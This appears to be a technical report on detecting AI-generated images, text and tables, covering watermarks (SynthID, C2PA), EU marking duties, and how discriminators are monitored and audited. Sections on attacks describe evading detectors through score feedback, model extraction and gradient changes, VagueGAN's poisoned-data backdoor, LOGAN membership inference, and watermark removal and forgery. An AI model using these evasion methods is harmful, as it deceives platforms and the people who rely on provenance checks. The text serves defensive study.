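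How serious this is in practice depends on whether generated data replaces real data or adds to it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that in a simple regression model, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations if each trained only on the previous one's output, but never exceeded about 1.64 times its starting value if the data accumulated. Developers usually add new data to old, so models across the field are unlikely to collapse suddenly. The risk is greater for a company that repeatedly fine-tunes a small model on its own output.

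A discriminator can remove much of the generated material from a dataset. If half of the items are generated, and the filter catches 95% of those and wrongly drops 1% of the real ones, generated items make up about 5% of what remains. But if the filter catches 26.6%, the rate at which detectors trained before GPT-5 caught that model's rewrites, the generated share falls only to 43%. The filter's log would show thousands of removed items but not that most of the generated ones had been missed.

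Drayson and colleagues (2025) used a text detector to sample likely human texts more often, rather than to delete suspicious ones. In tests on four small language models, this prevented collapse and gave better results than training on human text alone. A filter that deletes all generated text may therefore waste useful data. No filter can restore rare cases that the remaining data lacks, so a company should also keep an untouched archive of its original human data.

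### GAN discriminators as a screen for poisoned images

An attacker may also add mislabelled or subtly altered images to a training set. Smutny (2025) used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to test whether GAN discriminators could find such images. For each digit, Smutny trained a separate GAN on 1,000 clean images, then used its discriminator to check whether new images looked like normal examples of that digit.

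Smutny tested whether the discriminators could detect altered images by giving each one 2,000 images of its own digit, half of them with an added pattern. Every discriminator caught every altered image when the pattern had a size of 0.3, a large change equal to 30% of the range from black to white on the usual pixel scale. The discriminators were not sensitive enough to detect patterns smaller than 0.1, although patterns as small as 0.01 could still harm a classifier trained on images containing them.

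The threshold also made the task easier. Smutny set it at the average score of clean images, which produced a steady number of false alarms. If clean scores are spread evenly around their average, about half of the clean images fall below the threshold. A company with 100,000 clean images would then have to review or discard about 50,000 of them.

Mislabelled images were harder to catch when digits looked alike. The discriminator for 4 gave images of 1 and 9 higher scores than genuine 4s, so an attacker could have labelled either digit as 4 without the discriminator flagging them. Smutny sensibly recommends these discriminators only as a first layer, alongside other ways of detecting poisoned data. Photographs vary far more than handwritten digits, so the method needs new tests before anyone relies on it to screen photographs.

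### Separating a model's training images from its output

A company preparing data for its next image model may want to know whether a picture came from the previous model's training set or from the model itself. The two can be hard to tell apart because models sometimes reproduce training images almost exactly. In *MGI*, Zhao, Meintz and colleagues (2026) found that existing membership tests, which estimate whether a model trained on an image, often fail to distinguish them. The tests look for images to which the model assigns a high likelihood, but a model also assigns a high likelihood to its own output.

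Their method uses the model's autoencoder, the part that compresses an image and rebuilds it. It rebuilds the image *x* once to get *A*(*x*), rebuilds the result again, and calculates

*ρ* = error between *x* and *A*(*x*) / error between *A*(*x*) and *A*(*A*(*x*)).

A generated image has already come out of this autoencoder, so rebuilding it the first time changes it little and *ρ* is low. A photograph loses more detail the first time, so its *ρ* is higher. For example, a photograph with errors of 0.010 and then 0.002 would have a *ρ* of 5, while a generated image with errors of 0.0024 and then 0.002 would have a *ρ* of 1.2. For some models, the method also measures how much detail the image loses when the autoencoder rounds it to a fixed set of codes. After removing the generated images, the method runs an ordinary membership test on the rest.

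In tests on five image models, the method separated training images from generated ones with a true positive rate of 99.3–100% at a false positive rate of 1%. It also worked on 169 training images that one model had nearly copied, with a true positive rate of 93.5% at a false positive rate of 5%.

The method was much less reliable at distinguishing training images from real images the model had never seen, with rates from 17% to 99%. A company can therefore use it to keep its own model's output out of a new training set, but a negative result would not prove that the model never trained on a photographer's work. The method also requires access to the model, so it suits a company checking its own output better than a platform receiving images from unknown generators.

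### Approving synthetic data

Organisations often share synthetic tables when the real ones contain personal data. Before approving such a table, they need to know whether it is realistic and whether it reveals anything about real people. *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (Slokom, Slokom and Kante, 2026) uses language models to examine both questions. In each trial, a model received 20 rows from a real or synthetic census table, sometimes with summary statistics, and labelled the rows "real" or "synthetic".

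On one dataset, a small Llama model distinguished real tables from synthetic ones with 51.9% accuracy. It labeled 98.3% of the tables real, so its low accuracy is not good evidence that the synthetic data was realistic. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right every time on the same dataset. It detected, for example, that synthetic rows broke the fixed link between a person's level of education and its numerical code. Some rows also described a person as both "never married" and a "husband".

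Slokom and colleagues score a discriminator by the lower of its accuracy on real tables and its accuracy on synthetic ones. Llama scored 0% in every reported comparison, which reveals a bias that its overall accuracy hides. However, these results are limited because 90.6% of the 3,600 planned trials on this dataset failed, mostly due to usage limits, and only 50 of the valid answers came from Gemini.

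Accuracy near 50% can mean that the synthetic data is realistic or that the discriminator is weak. A simple statistical classifier was 53.8% accurate on one of the synthetic tables that Gemini recognised every time. Testers should therefore try several discriminators and confirm that each can detect a deliberately bad table. The effect of extra information is also hard to predict. On a second dataset, adding summary statistics cut Gemini's score for one type of synthetic table from 100% to 0%.

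Realism doesn't prove privacy. If a generator reproduced its training records, no discriminator could do better than chance, yet the table would expose every person in it. Slokom and colleagues treat near-chance accuracy as evidence of privacy, but they also warn against using their score as a guarantee, and the copying example supports the warning.

A privacy test has to compare the synthetic records with real people's records. One simple way is to hold back some real records before training the generator. If the synthetic records are much closer to the training records than to the held-back ones, the generator has probably memorised individuals. A company can then reject the synthetic table even if every discriminator classified its records as real. Membership tests add evidence, but passing them doesn't prove privacy either.

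### SynthID and signed content records

A discriminator has to infer where an item came from. Watermarks and signed records let the generator or camera supply that information directly. SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks, covers text, images, audio and video. Dathathri and colleagues described the text version in 2024. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. The model draws two candidates for the next token from its usual probabilities.
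2. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine a random-looking 0 or 1 for each candidate.
3. The system keeps the candidate with the higher number, or picks either one if they tie.
4. A detector with the same key later recalculates the numbers and averages them over the text.

Ordinary text averages about 0.5. If the two candidates always differ, watermarked text averages 0.75, because at least one of two random digits is a 1 three quarters of the time. Over 100 tokens, the average for ordinary text has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the watermarked average is five standard deviations above chance. But if the next word is so predictable that both candidates are the same half the time, the average is only 0.625, or 2.5 standard deviations above chance. The real system runs a tournament with many more candidates, but short and predictable texts still carry a weaker signal.

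Under C2PA, an open standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, a camera or program attaches a record of how it made or edited a file, adds a hash of the content and signs both. As with a signed model, a valid signature does not prove that the content can be trusted, since a camera can sign a photograph of a screen.

| Signal | If present | If absent |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID watermark | a generator with this watermark probably made at least part of the item | the item may be real, come from another generator, or be too short or heavily edited |
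| C2PA record | the signer vouches for the file's stated history | very little, because most real files never had a record and many services remove them |

Attackers can also remove or forge some of these signals, so even a positive result may be wrong. A platform can check the signed record first, then any watermark it can read, and use a discriminator on the remaining items.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are generated, and 60 of those carry a readable watermark. After a watermark check removes those 60, the discriminator receives the other 40 generated images and the 900 real ones. If it flags 95% of generated images and 1% of real ones, it flags 38 generated images and nine real ones, and misses two generated images. Without the watermark check, it would have missed five. But only 81% of its flags are correct, down from 91%, because the watermark check has already removed most of the generated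 images. The platform should recalculate the discriminator's threshold after adding a watermark check.

The remaining images may also be harder to classify than assumed in this example. Many will come from generators that add no watermark, including new ones that were not represented in the discriminator's training data. The two methods can therefore fail on the same images.

### Marking duties in the European Union

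Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of generative systems to mark their audio, image, video and text output in a machine-readable form, so that it can be detected as generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The requirement does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user supplied.

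Organisations that use these systems professionally have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes. When they publish generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, they must also disclose that it was generated, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. For clearly artistic or satirical works, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough.

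| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of deepfakes and public-interest text | August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks from systems that enter the market on or after August 2, 2026 | from market entry |
| Machine-readable marks from systems already on the market before then | December 2, 2026, under the amendment that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 |

The Act does not prescribe SynthID, C2PA or any other particular method. The European Commission's draft code of practice from December 2025 recommended combining several, because no single technique was sufficient.

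Article 50 applies to open-source generators, but someone who runs one on their own computer may be able to turn the marking off. The article does not require a platform such as Deezer to look for marks or run a discriminator. Platforms that want to recognise unmarked content will still need a discriminator, and they will have to keep testing it on new generators.

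## Attacks on discriminators and how they are monitored

Altering an item can cause a discriminator to misclassify it, even if the discriminator was trained on output from the same generator. The simplest alterations require no access to the discriminator, and many are not deliberate attacks, since phones and websites routinely compress, crop and resize images.

### Compression, blur and resizing

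JPEG compression discards fine detail that many discriminators use to detect generated images. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) measured the effect on five image detectors without retraining them or changing their thresholds. The table gives their balanced accuracy, averaged over 20 groups of test images. Random guessing would score 50%.

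| Detector | Original images | JPEG quality 50 | JPEG quality 30 | Half size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7% | 70.6% | 64.8% | 71.2% |
| DRCT | 73.4% | 67.7% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 74.2% | 70.5% | 75.4% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 81.9% | 74.7% | 92.7% |
| CuRe | 92.8% | 91.7% | 90.4% | 92.2% |

GAPL lost almost 17 points under the strongest compression but did slightly better on shrunken images, while DRCT lost more from shrinking. A company therefore has to test each kind of edit separately. CuRe is the paper's own detector, so an independent group should confirm its small losses.

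Ordinary edits also substantially weakened detectors in other benchmarks from 2026. In *TextRich* (2026), which covers text-heavy generated images, compression hurt the best detector more than the two other edits tested. *DailyBench* (2026) found that heavy blur reduced the accuracy of several strong detectors by more than 10%. RA-Det still outperformed three other detectors under compression, but Wang and colleagues tested only down to quality 85 and left deliberate attacks for future work.

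A badly built test set can hide how fragile a detector is. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), one detector seemed to improve when the images were compressed, partly because the real images in the dataset were already JPEGs and the detector could use the difference in file format. Saving every image at the same JPEG quality before the test halved the apparent gain in the area under the ROC curve, from 0.022 to 0.011. Nearly all of the remaining gain came from images made by one old generator.

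### Scores as feedback

An attacker with query access can compare two versions of a fake and keep the one the discriminator rates as less likely to be fake. *Position* (2026), a paper on watermarks for 3D scenes, describes an early case in which the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a music industry project, let the public query its watermark detector. Attackers had no unmarked originals or description of the watermarking method, but the detector's answers often gave them enough information to evade it.

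Exact scores help an attacker more than labels do. A score with three decimal places can carry about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000), while a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. Hiding the score slows attackers down, but they can still look for where the answer changes.

Query limits also slow attacks. Google's Gemini app allows about ten image checks per account in any 24 hours (*Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*). An attack that needed 10,000 checks would take 1,000 days from one account but ten days from 100 accounts, so the service also has to link accounts that share an owner.

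An attacker may also copy the discriminator through model extraction. Inputs that fool the copy often fool the original too, and the operator cannot see the attacker's work on the copy.

Attackers who have the discriminator's weights can calculate which changes will lower its score. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If an invisible change to each one moves the raw score by 0.0001, the changes together can move it by 15. A company that uses a published discriminator without modifying it gives attackers this access. Even a private discriminator may be partly exposed, because many consist of a small secret classifier on top of a public encoder such as CLIP or DINOv3.

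### VagueGAN and poisoned training data

An attacker who can change the training data can teach a discriminator to accept altered items. To try to plant a backdoor in a GAN's generator, *VagueGAN* (Faisal and Jhuma, 2025) added a third network to the GAN. At each training step, this network had a 30% chance of making faint changes to the real input image. The training labels marked these altered images as real, so the discriminator learned to accept them.

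Faisal and Jhuma then tested whether the discriminator's internal features could still be used to detect the altered images. They flagged the 10% of images with the most unusual features. Only 30% of the flagged images were altered, and these made up 10.5% of all the altered images, which is about as well as random flagging would have done.

The evidence for the backdoor itself is weaker. Adding a small square to the generator's input changed the same region of its output by 0.0236, about 1% of the range from black to white. The generator takes an image as input, so the square might have had this effect without a backdoor, and the paper gives no comparable figure for a clean generator. The main results also come from a setup built around a single image.

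The discriminator's failure follows directly from the labels. Smutny's discriminators, trained only on clean digits, did catch large alterations. A company could therefore keep one discriminator trained on an archived, trusted dataset and compare its scores with those of each retrained version. Items that only the newer version accepts are worth checking.

Appeals can also introduce poisoned training data. If a platform labels every successfully appealed item "real" and adds it to the training set, an attacker who wins appeals for generated items can gradually train the discriminator to accept more of them. The platform should train on appealed items only if it has independent evidence of their origin.

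### How a discriminator reveals its training data

During training, a GAN discriminator sees the same real images many times and may memorise them. It then scores them as more real than other genuine images. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis et al., 2017) used this to infer which images a GAN had trained on. The attack ran a large collection of images through the discriminator and guessed that the highest-scoring ones were the training set. It assumed the attacker knew how many images the training set contained.

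In the tests below, each GAN had trained on a random 10% of the collection. In the "output only" row, the researchers had no access to the target's discriminator, so they trained their own GAN on the target's output and used that GAN's discriminator.

| Target and access | Training images identified, faces | Training images identified, small objects |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, with its discriminator | 100% | 100% |
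| BEGAN, with its discriminator | 62% | 19% |
| DCGAN, output only | 40% | 37% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 10% |

These GANs were unusually easy to attack because they trained for hundreds of passes over only 1,323 images of faces or 6,000 of objects. A model trained on millions of images, a few times each, would probably reveal much less about its training data. But small training sets are common in medicine, where knowing that a person's scan was used may reveal their diagnosis. Hayes and colleagues found that the defences they tried either failed or made the generator much worse.

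The best protection is to delete the discriminator when training ends, or to guard it as carefully as the training data. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (2025) notes that the discriminator may leak information even if the generator generalises well, so checking the generator's output for copies is not enough. Hayes and colleagues assumed that the attacker had stolen a copy of the discriminator, but their method uses only its scores. A company that offered a GAN discriminator as a public detector with exact scores could therefore expose its training set even if nobody stole the model. The small classifiers in many stand-alone discriminators have much less capacity to memorise images than GAN discriminators do.

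A high score does not prove that the model trained on an image, because generated near-copies can score highly too. When Zhao and colleagues used three existing tests to separate memorised images from a model's own copies, the area under the ROC curve was only 58–62%.

### Watermark removal

Watermarks can survive everyday edits far better than the traces discriminators rely on. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Google's image watermark available to partner companies. They applied 30 kinds of edit to 10,000 images, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector found 99.98% of marked images after edits of random strength and 99.72% after the strongest edits, compared with 83.37% for the best rival after the strongest edits.

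These are Google's own results, and they do not cover deliberate removal. *MarkNull* (2026) reports that advanced attacks defeated SynthID in a test of 20 images. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026) reports that attacks on other watermarks reduced the share of hidden bits a detector could read correctly by 25–48%. If the detector had read every bit correctly before, a 48% reduction would leave it close to guessing. According to the EBU, an association of European broadcasters, internet users have already made tools they claim can remove SynthID.

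Text has less room than images for a hidden watermark, because readers notice changed words more easily than changed pixels. *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (Goedecke, 2026) takes the pessimistic view. However, a light paraphrase that can hide the origin of a paragraph may not hide that of a long report. In the simplified version of SynthID's text watermark, watermarked text scores 0.75 on average and ordinary text scores 0.5. If a paraphrase leaves only a fifth of the signal, the average falls to 0.55. Over 100 tokens, that is one standard deviation above chance, which is useless as evidence, but over 2,500 tokens it is five standard deviations above.

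### Forgery and its victims

Forgery puts a generator's mark on an item the generator did not make. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) found that an attacker with a single marked image could forge many current watermarks, because their detectors don't check whether a mark belongs to the image that carries it.

A watermark that resists removal may not resist forgery. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) found that some watermarks were easy to remove but hard to forge. BitMark strongly resisted removal, but attackers could forge it when the detector used a threshold low enough to filter training data. Owners of real images might want a forged watermark on them, since it could keep their work out of AI training sets. The developer would then lose real images from its training data without knowing.

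Removing the watermark from a fake gives an attacker no more than a generator without watermarks would. Forging a watermark can discredit a genuine photograph of a crime, or make a company's generator appear responsible for a defamatory image. The photographer may find it harder to defend the picture than someone whose image an ordinary discriminator has wrongly flagged, because people treat a watermark as near proof. A false positive rate of 0.1% does not protect against forgery, because it is measured on images without forged watermarks.

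One defence is to tie each mark to the content of its image, so that a copied mark fails on another image. SynthID's training encourages this, and *MetaSeal* (2025) and *SemBind* (2026) propose other ways to do it. Gowal and colleagues also suggest that the generator's owner store a compact fingerprint of every generated image, and accept a mark only if the image also matches a stored fingerprint. False matches become more common as the database grows, so the owner would have to delete old fingerprints and could no longer check older images this way.

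### Checks on a live discriminator

Each monitoring check catches some failures and misses others, so an operator needs several:

| Check | Sign of trouble | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score a fixed reference set every day | scores change although nobody released a new version | new generators and unfamiliar edits |
| Test samples from each new generator | low accuracy on that generator | private or modified generators |
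| Have people label flagged and unflagged items | more mistakes than in the last audit | rare mistakes, if the sample is small |
| Track the distribution of scores | an unusual number of items just below the threshold | an attacker with only a few items |
| Look for near-identical queries | linked accounts keep submitting small variations of one item | work on a stolen or copied discriminator |
| Count successful appeals | a rise for one language, style or camera | people who never appeal |

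The reference set should contain real and generated items in the same file formats, with copies at several levels of compression. After retraining a discriminator for a new generator, the operator should test it on the whole set again, because it may still perform poorly on edited images. *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) found that blur and compression worsened the performance of every method it tested, including its own method for keeping detectors updated.

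Attackers who adjust a fake until it passes may leave many items scoring just below the threshold. Suppose 2,000 uploads a day normally fall in that range. Chance alone would change the count by about 45 (the square root of 2,000), and normal changes in traffic would add to that. A jump to 3,000 deserves investigation even if the number of alarms stays the same.

Near-identical uploads are weaker evidence, because thousands of people may share the same popular picture. They are more suspicious if they come from a few linked accounts and stop as soon as one version passes. To detect them, the service has to keep a record of earlier uploads. Google's public SynthID portal keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). A 24-hour record could reveal a fast attack but not one that tries a new version every few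 days.

### Thresholds, versions and appeals

Operators sometimes have to move a threshold without retraining the model. Gowal and colleagues do this with a calibration set of *n* unmarked images. For a new image, they count the calibration images that score at least as high, *k*, and calculate

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*n* + 1).

Flagging an image only when *p* is at most 0.001 keeps the false positive rate at or below 0.1%, as long as new unmarked images resemble the calibration set. With 99 calibration images, *p* cannot fall below 0.01, so this threshold requires at least 999. Operators can use the same method for other discriminators and replace the calibration images when traffic changes. Gowal and colleagues also calculate a second *p* from marked images, which lets the system give no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

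The operator should store the threshold, the calibration set and the model's hash with every decision. Otherwise, a reviewer who runs a newer version during an appeal may get a different score and be unable to explain the original one. Watermark records must be kept even longer, because a company can update its detector but can't change the marks on images already in circulation. The detector therefore has to keep recognising old marks, and may remain exposed to their weaknesses.

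Wang and colleagues warn against letting RA-Det make high-stakes decisions automatically. An appeal should go to a person who judges the evidence before seeing the score. The picture's creator can submit drafts, project files or the camera's original file, which a forger with only the published picture would not have. Successful appeals undercount the detector's mistakes, because many people will not bother to appeal.

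### How many items an audit needs

Suppose a company tests its discriminator on 300 items known to be generated, and the discriminator catches all of them. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *m* is 0.99%, so the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. For *n* items with no misses, this upper bound is approximately 3/*n*. A single miss among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

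This bound applies only to items like those in the test. If all 300 came from one generator, it does not apply to items from other generators. The company must also choose the items without looking at the discriminator's verdicts, since a sample of flagged items cannot contain a miss.

An audit of 300 unflagged uploads is much less informative. On the platform with one million uploads a day, the discriminator catches 9,500 generated items and leaves 980,600 uploads unflagged. If reviewers read 300 of the unflagged uploads and find nothing generated, up to 1% of all unflagged uploads could still be generated. That is about 9,800 items, so the discriminator's miss rate could be as high as 51%.

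Reviewers can find misses faster by reading more of the items just below the threshold. If they read one in 20 of those and find 15 generated items, they can estimate that this range contains about 300. Each miss they report needs a second check, because reviewers make mistakes too. In the example, the discriminator misses 500 generated items, or 0.05% of unflagged uploads, so reviewers who mistook 1% of real items for generated ones would report about 20 false misses for every true one.

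Flagged items are easier to audit because mistakes among them are common. On this platform, about half of the flags are wrong, and a random sample of 400 flagged items would be enough to estimate that share to within about five percentage points.

### Public and restricted detectors

Google has gradually opened its watermark detector to more people. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced a portal in May 2025, which Google first tested with journalists, media professionals and researchers. In November 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced image checks for everyone who uses that app. The portal opened to anyone who signs in on October 6, 2026. It covers media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says that Apple will follow soon.

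According to *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), OpenAI has a public tool that checks for SynthID, C2PA records and other, undisclosed marks. Meta labels some generated content on its platforms but has no comparable public detector.

The main argument for public access is that outsiders can find faults the developer has missed or kept quiet about. *MarkNull*, for example, checked its results through Gemini because Google has not published its detection code. A public detector also lets people check an accusation made about their own work. However, an attacker can use the detector to find out whether a removal attempt has succeeded. *Position* therefore advises against relying on a public detector where security matters.

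Gowal and colleagues rank the risks by how much access outsiders have. The risk is lowest when a company uses watermarking only internally. If it sells watermarking as a service, customers can compare images before and after marking, which makes attacks easier. If it publishes the detector's weights, attackers can remove marks so easily that preventing forgery becomes the more important goal. They consider perfect security impossible. For their private system, they aim to make attacks by people with only query access too expensive to carry out at scale.

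Google's portal fits this aim fairly well. It keeps the weights private, limits daily use, bans automated bulk checks and, for images, reports only whether it detected a watermark. For video and audio, it also shows which segments contain the watermark, which gives attackers more feedback.

The same limits hinder honest testing. Rijo notes that the documents behind the portal give no accuracy rates. To confirm a false positive rate below 0.1%, an outsider would have to test about 3,000 unmarked images and get no false alarms. This would take 300 days at the Gemini app's quota of ten images a day. A well-funded attacker, however, could get around the quota by using more accounts. Restricting access also does not protect against compression or a forger who needs only one marked image.

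The best arrangement is probably a public detector that gives simple answers and limits daily queries, plus bulk access and exact scores for a few independent auditors. The auditors should publish error rates for each type of content and generator, and the operator should monitor their accounts as closely as any others, since somebody could steal them. To measure how much generated content is in circulation, auditors also need a representative sample of posts, which only the platforms can supply.
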